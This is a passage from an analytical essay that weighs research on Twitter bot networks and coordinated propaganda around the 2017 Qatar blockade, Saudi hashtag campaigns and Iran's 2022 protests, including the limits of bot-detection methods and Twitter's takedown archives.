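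By January 2018 the May spike had mostly disappeared from the graph, and the largest spike was in September 2017. Twitter had been suspending the older accounts, and operators had been opening or buying new ones. Such graphs therefore undercount old batches of accounts, and a sample taken months after an event is a poor guide to how many bots took part in it. Much of what the bots posted in January attacked the Iranian government and mentioned Qatar only in a hashtag.

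### Accounts from before the hack

The "Al Jazeera insults King Salman" sample contained 234 accounts created in April 2017. Their profiles all opposed the Qatari royal family. The owner of one claimed to be a Qatari citizen and called on readers to fight "the traitors and mercenaries of the Al Thani family", and another called for an end to Tamim's dictatorship. Many of the accounts used the same few profile texts. Jones concluded that some organisation or government had prepared a social media campaign against Qatar before the emir's alleged remarks.

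The opening dates alone do not prove this. Twitter records when an account opened, but the user can change the profile text at any time, and Jones collected these profiles on 28 May, four days after the hack. An operator could have bought month-old accounts and given them new profiles that week. The "bankroller of terror" hashtag is better evidence, because bots were posting on it before the speech appeared. But hostility between Qatar and its neighbours was not new. The scholar Maryam Al-Khater noted similar anti-Qatar trends in 2013, though it is unclear how many of the accounts behind them were bots.

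### The "channel of pigs"

The highest bot share in the study was on 23 June 2017, when the hashtag "We demand the closing of the channel of pigs" was trending. The Arabic word for pigs, *khanzira*, sounds much like *jazira*. According to MERIP, the hashtag appeared soon after the ultimatum demanding Al Jazeera's closure, and the suspicious accounts dominated the first wave of posts, which got it onto the trending list.

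Jones attributed about 5,800 of the 8,107 posts (71%) to 2,831 bots in about ten separate groups. These bots averaged only about two posts each, so the 144-posts rule would miss them if they posted as rarely elsewhere.

In Jones's results, the 71% is a share of posts, but his closing list gives it as a share of accounts, and MERIP likewise reports some 70% of "participating users". The 2,307 posts that didn't come from bots came from at most 2,307 accounts, so bots made up at least 55% of the accounts in the sample. Jones's list of samples gives 7,542 bot accounts, which is inconsistent with the other figures.

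### What the posts accused Qatar of

Jones also worked out what the bots were posting about. On "Al Jazeera insults King Salman" he found a network of about 2,338 accounts whose posts differed from one another and were in formal written Arabic, the language of newspapers and official statements. He coded about 1,000 of these posts by theme. Here are his counts, next to the demand that comes closest to each accusation:

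| Accusation | Posts | Closest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar supports terrorism in general | 357 | Cut ties with terrorist organisations |
| Qatar supports Israel | 161 | None |
| Qatar supports the Muslim Brotherhood | 106 | Cut ties with the Brotherhood |
| Qatar supports the Islamic State | 57 | Cut ties with the Islamic State |
| Qatar supports "Jews", often against Arabs | 55 | None |
| Qatar supports Iran | 52 | Reduce ties with Iran |
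| Qatar spreads discord | 27 | Close Al Jazeera and stop contacting neighbours' opposition groups |
| Qatar supports Zionism | 9 | None |

The other posts were mostly general abuse, such as the claim that Qatar backs everything that destroys the Arab world. Bots on the hashtag also shared professional-looking graphics. One put Tamim's face on the Iranian flag, and another, titled "Qatar Media Snake", named journalists and public figures including David Hearst and Wadah Khanfar. The demands named none of them, but all had worked for or contributed to outlets that the four states wanted closed.

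About 600 of the 1,000 posts match a demand, and they appeared more than three weeks before the four states issued their list. The same people may have planned the posts and the demands, but Saudi and Emirati television had been making these accusations since the night of the hack, and any supporter who watched could have repeated them. Jones also used the demands as a reference when he looked for likely themes, and he published no check by a second reader, so the match may look a little closer than it was.

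The 225 posts about Israel, Zionism and Jews do not correspond to any demand, but they do match the planted speech. Egypt Today's (2017) report on the emir's alleged remarks that week included a claim that Qatar had warm relations with Israel. Jones thinks the theme was meant to appeal to Arab anger over Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. Some of the posts used openly antisemitic language. The accusation also had its own hashtag, "Qatarael", which merged the two countries' names.

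### Bots on both sides

Jones studied hashtags that were hostile to Qatar. Nimmo worked with BBC Arabic on hashtags from both sides and found thousands of bots in more than a dozen networks between May and September 2017. He plotted the posts on each hashtag minute by minute, looked for sudden jumps, and examined the accounts that caused them.

Qatar's supporters launched "Qatar is not alone" on 24 May, the day of the hack. At 19:26 traffic more than doubled within a minute. The whole jump came from 300 reposts of a single prayer for the emir and his people, scores of them within two seconds. Three of the accounts were named "Blue" and had nearly identical handles. They were a few days old, had each posted more than 5,000 times, and reposted material in many languages, little of it Arabic. Nimmo concluded they were bots for hire. A second jump came from accounts that used pictures of famous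 footballers and mixed political reposts with verses from the Quran. He thought this network was local.

Saudi Arabia's supporters also rented bots. On 21 July, shortly after "Tamim the Glorious", a hashtag honouring the emir, began to trend, an account posted a doctored picture to make him look foolish. Accounts called PinkyRed9, PinkyBrown13 and PinkyWhite13, with Korean pop stars as their profile pictures, reposted it almost simultaneously. But most bots on the Saudi side posted in Arabic about local people and events, and some gave Saudi Arabia as their location. Bots on this side once produced 54 reposts in one second.

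On 19 September the "Tamim the Glorious" hashtag returned and drew more than 90,000 reposts in a few hours. Some of the reposts came from accounts that had previously posted in Turkish about life and sport in Turkey. These accounts reposted one pro-Qatar message 449 times in two seconds. Turkey backed Qatar in the dispute. Somebody in Qatar may have hired the network, or its owner may have volunteered it. Someone elsewhere may also have built it to look Turkish, although that would have been a lot of work for one brief appearance. Twitter suspended the accounts before Nimmo could archive them, so he left the question open.

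According to the BBC's write-up of the same investigation, bots pushed most of the posts on both sides' main hashtags, but Nimmo's article gives no overall bot share and describes a mixture of people and bots. The BBC quotes Nimmo as calling it "utterly implausible" that people ran a hundred accounts that posted 1,410 times in five hours. If that is the total for all hundred accounts, each posted about 14 times, which a keen supporter could easily do. The bursts of several hundred reposts in two seconds are much stronger evidence of automation.

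### Saud al-Qahtani's hashtags

Saud al-Qahtani, nicknamed the "minister of flies", ran the Saudi royal court's Center for Studies and Information Affairs. Bellingcat's *Lord of the Flies* (2019) describes him as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's chief propagandist and enforcer, whose responsibilities included hacking and monitoring critics.

During the crisis, Saud al-Qahtani started hashtags from a Twitter account in his own name. In August 2017 he asked users to post the names of anyone who had supported Qatar under #TheBlacklist, and promised that those on the list would be followed "from now", according to Middle East Eye's *Tweet names of Qatar sympathisers to 'blacklist'*. Around the same time, "Saud's account to reach a million followers" was the top trend in Saudi Arabia, according to Al Bawaba's *Has Gulf Twitter Finally Realized How Hashtags Work*.

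On 27 August al-Qahtani launched the hashtag "Qadhafi of the Gulf", an insult comparing the emir to the Libyan dictator. Traffic peaked within minutes, then fell, with several short spikes on the way down. Al-Qahtani wrote the four most reposted posts, which together drew 18,662 reposts, almost 55% of the traffic Nimmo recorded on the hashtag. On other hashtags that al-Qahtani started, reposts of his messages made up 25% to 65% of the total. The BBC credits him with the top five posts on "Qadhafi of the Gulf" and 66% of the traffic. Neither Nimmo nor the BBC explains the difference, which may come from scans of different lengths.

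Reposts in the Gulf usually go to a handful of prominent accounts, so al-Qahtani, a royal adviser with about a million followers, would probably have had a large share without any help. Nimmo still thought his dominance highly unusual. He found bots behind most of the later spikes, but the first minutes were a mixture of bots and people, some with verified accounts. A large proportion of the accounts that amplified al-Qahtani looked human, and Nimmo compared the pattern to people "reacting to an agreed signal". In *A Storm of Tweets*, Leber and Abrahams (2019) mention anonymous comments that the Saudi government passed on its preferred messages through private messaging apps, which is one way such a signal could have reached people. If so, many of al-Qahtani's reposts were organised but not automated, and a search for bots would miss them.

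Al-Qahtani lost his post over his alleged role in the killing of Khashoggi, and Twitter suspended his account in September 2019. According to Good Authority's *Saudi, UAE Twitter takedowns won't curb rampant disinformation on Arab Twitter*, Twitter did not publish an archive of his posts and said it had no evidence linking his account to wider information operations. Outside researchers could see that bots reposted him but could not tell whether he had ordered them to. DFRLab's *Suspicious Twitter accounts promote Saudi Arabia, call for reinstating Saud Al-Qahtani* (2023) identified 28 accounts that were posting similar messages in August 2023, mostly in English, including requests for his return.

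### Invented Qatari dissidents

The campaign also tried to show that Qataris themselves wanted their rulers gone. Bots often reposted Khalid al-Hail, who led a Qatari opposition abroad. Saudi Arabia also promoted Sheikh Abdullah bin Ali Al Thani, a little-known member of the royal family, as a mediator. He joined Twitter on 18 August 2017, and Al Bawaba reported that he soon had 290,000 followers. The campaign could build on these real figures, but it lacked large numbers of ordinary Qataris who wanted the same.

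On 21 August al-Qahtani posted a screenshot of Qatar's trending list with "Leave Tamim" at the top. He also reposted an anonymous poll showing a majority for the emir's removal, then warned that any attempt to use foreign forces against a peaceful movement of the Qatari people would be a war crime. But when Jones sampled the hashtag, he found about 2,100 bots, and most of the accounts gave their location as Saudi Arabia. It is unclear how a mostly Saudi hashtag topped the list in Qatar, though a few posts from accounts that claimed to be there may have been enough.

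Many Qataris seem to have understood what was happening. MERIP reports that prominent Qatari users, including Abdullah Al-Athbah, whom it describes as al-Qahtani's counterpart, answered with "Tamim is Everywhere" and "No Participation in a Suspicious Hashtag". The second also trended.

The operators took more care with the hashtag "Our hearts are with Tamim but not the two Hamads", the most popular trend in Qatar on 12 and 13 January 2018. "The two Hamads", which Qatar's critics often use as an insult, are Tamim's father, the former emir Hamad bin Khalifa, and the former prime minister Hamad bin Jassim. This time more accounts gave their location as Qatar than anywhere else. An anti-Qatar user posted screenshots of the accounts, with "Qatar" circled on each, and praised God that some Qataris were coming to their senses. Jones judged that every account in the screenshots was a bot. Of the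 accounts on the hashtag, 463 were created on 2 April 2017. They were already nine months old, so a filter against new accounts might not have caught them.

### From the trending list to the BBC

News coverage carried some of these hashtags to people who never saw them on Twitter. BBC Arabic's trends service covered "Al Jazeera insults King Salman" and described it as the top trend in the region. Jones had found that up to 4,375 of the 21,387 accounts using it, about 20%, seemed automated. The other 80% did not, so the BBC was reporting on a real argument, but it could not tell its readers how much of the hashtag's rank was due to bots.

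The story about soldiers' pay, which the service covered on 7 July, was worse because there was no real event behind it. Jones traced it to an account that claimed to be in Egypt and had posted what looked like a screenshot of a Reuters article, with a headline about Qatar cutting its public salary index by 35% because of the boycott. Reuters had no such article on its website, and the headline was wrongly capitalised. Bots then promoted the hashtag about soldiers' benefits, and many real people commented on it. The BBC later removed the hashtag from its story, though Jones could still find it on the BBC's Facebook page. Less than a year later, BBC Arabic broadcast the results of its investigation with Nimmo into the same kind of manipulation.

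Egypt Today, published in one of the blockading countries, reported on 30 May 2017 that Twitter users in the Gulf were heavily criticising Qatar. It cited a trending hashtag, "Qatar insults King Salman", with more than 104,000 posts. The article mentioned Qatar's claim that hackers had planted the speech, but added that Gulf countries were treating the remarks as genuine. Jones did not sample the hashtag, so it is not known how many of the posts came from bots.

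### Who ran the accounts

Each side accused the other of manipulating Twitter. On 6 July 2017 the Saudi information minister, Awwad Saleh Al Awwad, told the news agency AFP that the kingdom had found more than 23,000 accounts "driven by Qatar", according to The Jordan Times' *Saudi Arabia accuses Qatar of using Twitter to stoke dissent* (2017). One of his examples, @mujtahidd, does not look like a bot. It belongs to an anonymous critic with more than 1.8 million followers who claims inside knowledge of the Saudi royal household. Qatar's government thanked Twitter for removing fake accounts and said that this had helped to reduce the propaganda against it during the blockade, according to its *Statement from the Government Communications Office Regarding Recent Announcements by Twitter*.

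In his 2019 article, Jones names no operator and writes that it is difficult to determine exactly who was behind the bots. He points to the overlap with the demands and to the accounts that opened shortly before the crisis. In 2018, he and Abrahams had written more directly that Gulf regimes create thousands of bots or order their creation. The more cautious version fits the evidence better, because neither the opening dates nor the posts show who paid for the bots. Nimmo also notes that networks focused on local matters need not be government-run, because commercial operators exist in many countries.

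Jones collected the data in 2017 and early 2018 and was still at Exeter University in Britain in June 2018. When he published the article in 2019, he was at Hamad bin Khalifa University in Qatar, and he later moved to Northwestern University in Qatar. His job in Qatar gives readers a reason to check his choice of hashtags, which covered attacks on Qatar and left out the pro-Qatar campaigns that Nimmo found in the same months. It gives them less reason to doubt the counts, because account opening dates were public and anyone with access to the API could have repeated the exercise on a pro-Qatar hashtag.

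## Tests of whether pro-government posts come from bots: Saudi Arabia in 2018, the region in 2019 and 2020, Iran in 2022

Jones's Qatar hashtags cannot show how common bots are, because he picked hashtags that looked full of them. By 2020 Alexei Abrahams, who had worked with Jones on detecting bots, thought manipulation was becoming the default explanation for any post that agreed with the Saudi government. He and Andrew Leber therefore started by assuming that pro-government posts came from real people, then looked for evidence strong enough to change their minds.

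### The assumption that supporters are real

Abrahams and Leber's null hypothesis was that pro-government posts on Middle Eastern Twitter are "organic", meaning that nobody controls the accounts centrally. They would keep this assumption unless the data made it hard to believe. People may post praise because they support their rulers or hope to gain by seeming to. Thousands of Iraqis, for example, volunteered for paramilitary groups under Saddam Hussein, even after the uprising of 1991. Fear may also stop critics from posting, so that most of what remains is praise. Saudi Arabia, for example, has punished even minor criticism harshly since 2017.

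The alternative is that centrally run accounts, operated by software or employees, have overrun the discussion. Abrahams and Leber most expected to find this in Saudi Arabia, because its government had even recruited spies inside Twitter.

The null hypothesis that pro-government posts are organic could hold even if the government directed them. If a minister telephoned fifty celebrities and told them what to post, and their fans reposted it, no bots would be involved. Abrahams and Leber would still count the posts as organic in the narrower sense, which includes posts written out of fear. Their test can show who operates the accounts but not how much the government influences those people.

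### Two hashtags about arrested women

In May 2018 Saudi Arabia arrested Loujain al-Hathloul, Eman al-Nafjan, Aziza Yousef and several other campaigners for women's right to drive. Sympathisers started the hashtag "Where are the activists?" to demand their release. The day after the news became official, an account called SaudiFalcon9 used the hashtag to attack the activists. Other nationalists joined in, and hostile posts soon outnumbered friendly ones. A second hashtag, "Agents of the Embassies", was used from the start to attack the activists as spies.

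Abrahams and Leber first drew up a shortlist of "influencers", the users who together received 80% of the reposts on a hashtag. They sorted these users into camps by looking at who reposted whom and reading what they wrote. In December 2019 they checked which of the accounts on the hashtag still existed. Twitter had suspended many bots in the meantime, so a camp that relied on bots should have lost more of its reposters. For "Where are the activists?", the camps compared like this:

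| | Activists' defenders | Activists' opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts from accounts that Twitter later suspended | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Reposts from accounts that later disappeared through deletion | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Skew of posts and reposts over time | 0.9 to 1.2 | 2.5 |

The difference in suspensions is too small to be meaningful. Much of the opponents' share came from two accounts, a news site and a self-styled influencer, which received 36% and 51% of their reposts from accounts that Twitter later suspended. Without these two, the opponents had a smaller share of suspicious reposts than the defenders. This suggests that somebody was boosting those two accounts rather than the whole campaign.

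These percentages cover only reposts of the influencers. Accounts that Twitter later suspended produced 18% of all posts and reposts on the hashtag, so they must have been much more common in the rest of the traffic. That traffic attracted less attention, but bots that fill a hashtag without getting many reposts would appear there.

Only the last row of the table, skew, separates the camps. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a high value here means that most of the activity came in an early burst and the rest trailed off slowly. Abrahams and Leber also compared 54 individual posts by opponents with 34 by defenders. The opponents' posts collected their reposts sooner on average, though the two sets overlapped. Somebody may have asked the account owners to post at the same time, or keen nationalists may have been watching their favourite accounts.

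For comparison, Abrahams and Leber looked at "Sound of Explosion in Riyadh", a hashtag from November 2017, when a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came down over or near the city. Its skew was also 2.5, and nobody had to organise that burst of posts. However, a whole city can hear an explosion at once, while a post attacking a women's rights activist reaches its readers one by one. The comparison shows that real people can react that fast, but it doesn't explain why only one of the two camps did.

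Abrahams and Leber found some bots on "Where are the activists?", including 127 accounts opened on a single day. Accounts they judged likely to be bots produced about 4% of its posts and reposts. They also tested whether accounts that were later suspended had reposted a post earlier than other accounts did, as would happen if someone were using bots to launch it. This was the case for the post SaudiFalcon9 used to begin the takeover, and they call this result their strongest evidence of manipulation. But SaudiFalcon9 later criticised the government over a Russian circus, so they think the account's owner was promoting himself.

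The hashtag "Agents of the Embassies" showed fewer signs of bot activity, although SaudiNews50, an account loosely tied to Saudi influence operations, was the first to use it. Only 6% of its posts and reposts came from accounts that Twitter later suspended, and about 2% came from likely bots. News sites and media figures received the largest share of the early reposts. Monther72, a prominent user of the hashtag, was rumoured to be a cover for Saud al-Qahtani, but the test showed no sign that bots had launched his posts.

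In June 2018, conservative Saudis used the hashtag "Naked Russian Women in Riyadh" to complain about circus performers' costumes, and the government dismissed the head of its entertainment authority. The state had approved the circus, so it probably did not organise the complaints. Even so, 17% of the posts on that hashtag came from accounts that Twitter later suspended, almost three times the share on "Agents of the Embassies". Abrahams and Leber concluded that official and media attention had driven the campaign against the activists.

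### 279 hashtags

Three or four Saudi hashtags cannot represent a region, so Abrahams and Leber also examined 279 hashtags from October 2019 to January 2020. In those months, Turkey invaded north-eastern Syria, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and mass protests took place in Lebanon, Iraq and Iran. Regional experts affiliated with the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had picked the hashtags by following events.

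For each hashtag they counted the users whose accounts had opened in a creation-date spike. They also took a random sample of up to 1,000 users and checked how many of the accounts Twitter had suspended or their owners had deleted. All the figures are shares of users, not of posts:

| | Mean | Median | Weighted by number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in a creation-date spike | 6.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
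| Later suspended or deleted | 8.8% | 7.0% | 4.4% |

The weighted figures are lower because both shares were lower in larger hashtags. A few small, highly suspicious hashtags also raised the mean for suspended and deleted accounts.

Abrahams and Leber suggest that bots have attracted so much attention because researchers tend to study small hashtags, where bots are more common, since large ones are hard to download and store. They offer this explanation tentatively, but Jones's Qatar samples fit it. The two smallest, with 2,050 and 8,107 posts, had the highest proportions of bots.

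Some of the 6.1% is probably due to chance. If the users of a hashtag had opened their accounts at random, at an average of one a day (about 4,000 accounts over eleven years), the standard deviation would be 1, and the rule would flag any day with four or more new accounts. Those days would contain about 8% of all the accounts. The share would be about 5% at ten accounts a day and about 3% at a hundred. These figures are close to those Abrahams and Leber measured, and they also fall as the number of accounts grows. Their spike counts are therefore good evidence that mass-produced accounts were rare, but weak evidence that small hashtags had more of them. The suspension check is better evidence for that, because its sample was random and capped in size.

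### What the low figures leave out

Abrahams and Leber describe their 6.1% as an overestimate, but that is true only for bots created in batches. The estimate can miss bots if their operator opens three accounts a day or buys old ones, because this leaves no spike in account creation dates.

A small share of users can also write a large share of posts. If 6% of the accounts on a hashtag each post ten times as often as the other accounts, they write about 39% of its posts.

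Suspension is also a rough measure, because it catches only what Twitter noticed. In *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021), researchers collected about 7,900 live accounts that had interacted with, or resembled, accounts Twitter had already tied to Turkey's ruling party. A year later, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them, or 31%. If most of the others were also part of the operation, a count of suspensions would miss about two-thirds of it. Twitter could also be slow to suspend accounts. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (2022) cites research on more than two million suspended accounts, over 60% of which had been active for more than two years before suspension. Twitter had about a year and a half to catch the accounts on the activists' hashtags, and probably less than a year to catch those in the 279-hashtag sweep.

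The measure also mistakes some real people for bots. Twitter suspended people for abuse as well as spam, and some owners may delete their accounts out of fear. After the arrests of May 2018, Saudis who had defended the activists online had good reason to do so. That might explain why the defenders lost more reposters to deletion.

But the biggest limitation is the choice of hashtags. Abrahams and Leber call their 279 "obviously nonrandom". The experts chose them because they concerned important events, and many people who used them would have been protesters, journalists or bystanders. If the government's supporters were a small part of this group, a high share of them could have been bots even though the share among all users was low. The evidence on supporters alone comes from the Saudi hashtags, and Abrahams and Leber examined only a handful of those.

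### Cyber knights

Abrahams and Leber based the term "cyber knights" on a comparison by the technology writer Venkatesh Rao, who likened leading figures in online quarrels to knights who call their followers into battle for fun and fame. In their use, a cyber knight is a real person with a large following who promotes the official line out of conviction, for personal gain or under pressure from the authorities, while bots are the common soldiers. Fans who repost a cyber knight's messages within minutes can look like a centrally coordinated network.

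The argument depends on a few Twitter users receiving most of the reposts. On the hashtag about Khashoggi's murder, for example, a small group received nearly all of them. A government that wants to steer such a conversation needs to win over or frighten only a few dozen people, and Abrahams and Leber say there are dozens of known cases in which authorities have tried.

Knights are harder to control than bots. In 2020 Saudi state television criticised pro-Saudi accounts that had accused other Saudis of lacking patriotism and had given the impression of having state backing. Some of the people behind these accounts replied that their critics were working with foreign enemies. The need to criticise the accounts on television suggests that officials did not control them.

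Still, Abrahams and Leber inferred the role of the knights mostly from the shortage of bots and the concentration of reposts. They did not interview any knights, and they say researchers will have to look beyond Twitter to find out why such people post. Their evidence supports their conclusion that voluntary loyalty is plausible.

### Reading 1,388 supporters of the Iranian government

Mahsa Amini, 22, died in Tehran on 16 September 2022 after Iran's morality police arrested her for not wearing the hijab as the law requires. Protests spread across the country, and #MahsaAmini became the most used hashtag on Persian Twitter, even though Iran blocks the site and people there need VPNs to reach it. The government's supporters also posted in large numbers.

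Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, read these supporters' posts to find out who they were. They started with more than 202 million Persian posts that used the hashtag between 15 September and 15 November 2022, and kept those that had gained over 1,000 likes in a day. This left 78,088 posts by 10,308 users. Five coders read each user's profile, pictures and posts, followed the replies on Twitter, and found 1,388 pro-government accounts with 6,170 popular posts between them.

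The coders judged that about 84% of these accounts were probably not part of a coordinated inauthentic campaign. About 46.5% used their real identity, another 25% were partly identifiable, and only about 4% were fake. The coders classed 75% as radical supporters, 7% as moderate supporters and 18% as "suspicious", meaning accounts that seemed to be infiltrating the opposition. Ordinary users made up 63% of the accounts and wrote 26% of the posts. Well-known elite accounts made up 25% of the accounts and wrote 53% of the posts. These elite accounts resemble Abrahams and Leber's knights.

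The researchers also coded the posts by tactic, and the most common was incivility, at almost 40%. Supporters changed the protest slogan "Woman, life, liberty" by replacing "life" with a similar-sounding Persian word for debauchery, called the protesters prostitutes, and almost always wrote "riots" instead of "protests". About 23% of the posts were meant to raise morale, such as praise for the supreme leader, boasts about missiles, or cheerful remarks about daily life that implied nothing was wrong. Conspiracy theories and false information made up about 8.4% each, so a study that looked only for false claims would have missed most of these posts.

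Kermani and colleagues describe the supporters' activity as probably highly organised but not necessarily automated. In one case, an elite account posted a picture of Islamic State fighters in a street as a warning of what would follow if the government fell, and less prominent users copied the picture and caption. At other times many accounts, each in slightly different words, asked readers to recite the *salawat*, a blessing on the Prophet and his family. The researchers call this "idea astroturfing" because the accounts share a theme but no text. Software that searches for identical posts would not find it.

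This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 84% of the accounts were probably not coordinated. The researchers may count only fake or hired accounts as coordinated, which would exclude a real civil servant who posts on request. They suggest that Iran can easily give such tasks to state employees, because promotion depends on obedience, but they have no direct evidence that it did. Supporters who share a religion and a favourite television host could also independently post about the same theme on the same day.

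### The filter of 1,000 likes

The filter kept about one post in 2,600. It selected accounts that already had an audience, which the companion preprint, *Hashtag activism and its enemies*, accurately calls "influential". A bot that only reposted could not have entered the sample, even if it had reposted every message in it.

Studying only original posts would leave out most activity. *(Dis)information wars* (Casillas, Farboodi and colleagues, 2024) used a nearly complete archive of Persian posts from September 2019 to March 2023. After the protests began, users sent an average of 48.7 million reposts, 13.3 million replies and 2.6 million original posts a month. There were nearly nineteen reposts for each original post.

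Bots can also produce likes, so a post that reached 1,000 likes with their help would count as the popular work of a real person. Kermani and colleagues read the accounts that wrote the posts but not those that liked or reposted them. Their study shows that the most visible supporters were mostly real, but it does not establish their conclusion that automated accounts played a minor role in the suppression as a whole.

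During later protests in January 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) found at least 289 accounts on X that posted identical Persian text within a minute of one another. FDD is a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, but matching timing and wording are good evidence of coordination whoever reports them. The accounts seemed to be a mix of software and people, and most of the matching posts were replies to other users. Replies seldom get 1,000 likes, so a sample like Kermani's would probably have contained few of these accounts.

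### Accounts that pretend to be dissidents

Searching for pro-government accounts also misses those that hide their loyalty, as Kermani and colleagues acknowledge. Their "suspicious" category includes only the cases that coders noticed. *The invisible side of manipulation* (Kermani, 2025) describes more of these accounts, based partly on two years of observing Persian Twitter. On the night that Iran executed the prisoner Mohammad Ghobadlou, accounts that appeared to be protesting named the wrong prison, and Kermani thinks they wanted to keep crowds away from the right one. Other accounts, with women's names and attractive photographs, posted the same joke about being single and may have been trying to turn the conversation to dating.

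Kermani says that such users may not work for the state. A real person can also get the name of a prison wrong. He argues that the doubt helps the government, because dissidents who suspect one another cannot organise.

Casillas and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such accounts. They sorted Persian-language users into open propagandists, ordinary users and a group they call "unsafe", which contains impostors who win protesters' trust and then spread false stories. Unsafe accounts spread fake news far more effectively than open propagandists. In simulations based on false stories that circulated during the protests, blocking the unsafe accounts reduced the spread substantially, while blocking the propagandists made little difference.

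However, the unsafe group also includes genuine users who had actively but unknowingly spread false stories. The researchers therefore defined the group partly by the behaviour they then measured, so their result doesn't show how much of the spread came from impostors. It also doesn't show who the impostors worked for, since the researchers say that opposition groups use them too.

### Higher estimates for Persian Twitter

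Other researchers have found much more automation in Persian debates. Most of them used Botometer, the later name of the BotOrNot program.

Mohammadi, Moradi and colleagues (2022), in *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*, collected 8.8 million posts by 153,115 users on 97 trending hashtags about Iran's 2021 presidential election. The users divided into one camp that wanted people to vote and another that called for a boycott, with almost no contact between them. The researchers took the 1% of accounts with the most reposts in each camp and used Botometer to estimate the probability that each was automated. The average was 0.81 for the voting camp and 0.78 for the boycott camp. Within two weeks of the election, 7.53% of the voting camp's accounts and 7.16% of the boycott camp's had disappeared.

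This is nearly the opposite of what Kermani and colleagues found, because here the most prominent accounts looked like bots. Both results could be correct, since the events were a year apart. But a Botometer score describes how an account behaves, and a keen activist can behave much like a bot, whereas Kermani's coders could read a profile and recognise a well-known television host. Running Botometer on their 1,388 accounts would have shown how often the two methods disagree.

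Farzam, Moradi and colleagues (2023), who included two members of Mohammadi's team, warn in *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter* that Botometer should never be used to label individual accounts. They compared its scores for 668 Persian-language accounts with the judgements of people who had examined those accounts, and found that the scores of bots and genuine users overlapped widely. Mohammadi and colleagues treated accounts scoring above 0.75 as probably automated, while Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.06.

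Farzam and colleagues used the scores only to compare groups. They collected more than a million posts on eleven topics between June 2019 and January 2020, a period that includes Abrahams and Leber's sweep. One topic was a dispute over a driver for the ride-hailing company Snapp, who made a passenger leave his car because she was not wearing a hijab. Accounts that scored as automated posted about it earlier and more often than others, and used words such as "law-breaker" and "dignity" that matched the state's position. In posts about Valentine's Day, the two groups behaved alike.

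The scores were higher in divisive political discussions than in apolitical ones, but accounts in the divisive discussions were only slightly more likely to disappear. The odds that Twitter would suspend an account, or that its owner would deactivate it, were 1.06 times as high after a divisive discussion. If 5% of the accounts in an apolitical discussion had disappeared, about 5.3% would have disappeared in a divisive one. Among the tenth of users with the most reposts, the odds were 1.94 times as high. The suspicious accounts were therefore concentrated among the most influential users and would be barely visible in an average over all users.

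Dehghan, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating bots and coordinated influence campaigns in Twitter discussions*, show how a low average can hide a concentration of bots. They collected 5.6 million posts by 757,927 accounts about the Iranian protests of 2019–20, which began over fuel prices. In preliminary results, two of the twenty largest clusters of users had unusually many accounts with high Botometer scores. One was a pro-government cluster of 23,755 accounts, and the other was a cluster of 14,052 accounts that attacked the government in Arabic. Even if every account in both clusters were a bot, they would make up only 5% of all the accounts, which is about the average bot share that Abrahams and Leber found across the region in the same months. The bot share among pro-government posts alone would be much higher.

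### Bots and newcomers on the protesters' side

In *Bots Versus Humans*, Bayat Makou and Tafreshi contrast pro-government bots with human critics in 4.2 million Persian posts from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. But the government's opponents have used automation too. In *Online Performance of Civic Participation*, Honari and Alinejad (2022) traced a bot-like network tied to the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group, in a debate about women's rights around Iran's 2016 parliamentary election. They judged that it had little influence inside Iran. In *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018) found bots in a set of about 900,000 posts from around the protests of early 2018 and linked them to the negative tone of the debate. According to Dehghan and colleagues, that study covered only posts in English.

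In 2022 Jones applied the creation-date method to the protesters. He told CNN (2022) that of 108,000 accounts using the hashtag #OpIran, around 13,000 were created in September, mostly in the ten days or so after Amini's death, compared with a monthly average of 500 in the sample. He thought this indicated manipulation but was not conclusive evidence of it. He said the Iranian diaspora, the MEK, and American and Israeli supporters of regime change might be involved.

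Many of the new accounts also had an innocent explanation. Khorramrouz, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2023) note in *For Women, Life, Freedom* that "Download Twitter" was one of the most popular Google searches from Iran that month. They compared when different groups of users had opened their accounts, including a baseline group who had used common Persian words. Account creation spiked around September 2022 among users of #MahsaAmini, of a hashtag supporting the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and of #ExecuteThem, which called for executions, but it also spiked in the baseline group. A crisis that makes people join Twitter produces the same graph as an operator who opens accounts in bulk, so researchers who looked only at creation dates would have flagged thousands of real protesters.

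To see which group's account creation dates differed most from those of ordinary users, they used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It was 0.15 for #MahsaAmini, 0.25 for the Khamenei hashtag and 0.46 for #ExecuteThem. The pro-government accounts therefore had more unusual creation dates, which is some evidence that more of them were fake. But the divergence was also higher in smaller hashtags, which had 655,303, 71,484 and 5,130 users respectively, and Abrahams and Leber had found that unusual creation dates were more common in small hashtags whatever their politics.

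## The networks Twitter tied to Saudi, Emirati, Egyptian, Turkish and Iranian actors, 2018 to 2022

Outside researchers worked from public data, without Twitter's sign-in records, which might have identified an operator. In October 2018 Twitter began publishing archives of accounts it had suspended and tied to governments or their contractors. By early 2022 it had released 37 of these datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts, according to X. Twitter (2021) reported that more than 26,000 researchers had downloaded or requested them by the end of 2021.

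Each archive contained the accounts' profiles, posts, pictures and videos, but not posts that had already been deleted. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, Twitter replaced names and user numbers with codes, in case it had included a real person's account by mistake.

Twitter published a dataset only when it believed it could reliably link a network to a state, and it explained little about how it made those links. Its announcements mentioned "technical signals" without listing them, though these probably included shared sign-in details. The company also acted on tips and other outside information.

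*God says we are right!* (Fawzi, Ross and Magdy, 2026), a study of how propaganda accounts quote scripture, used 15 datasets from the Middle East. The table below gives their totals, and the last column shows posts per account.

| Where Twitter placed the network | Datasets | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 5,968 | 32.3 million | 5,400 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 4,248 | 1.3 million | 300 |
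| Egypt | 1 | 2,541 | 7.9 million | 3,100 |
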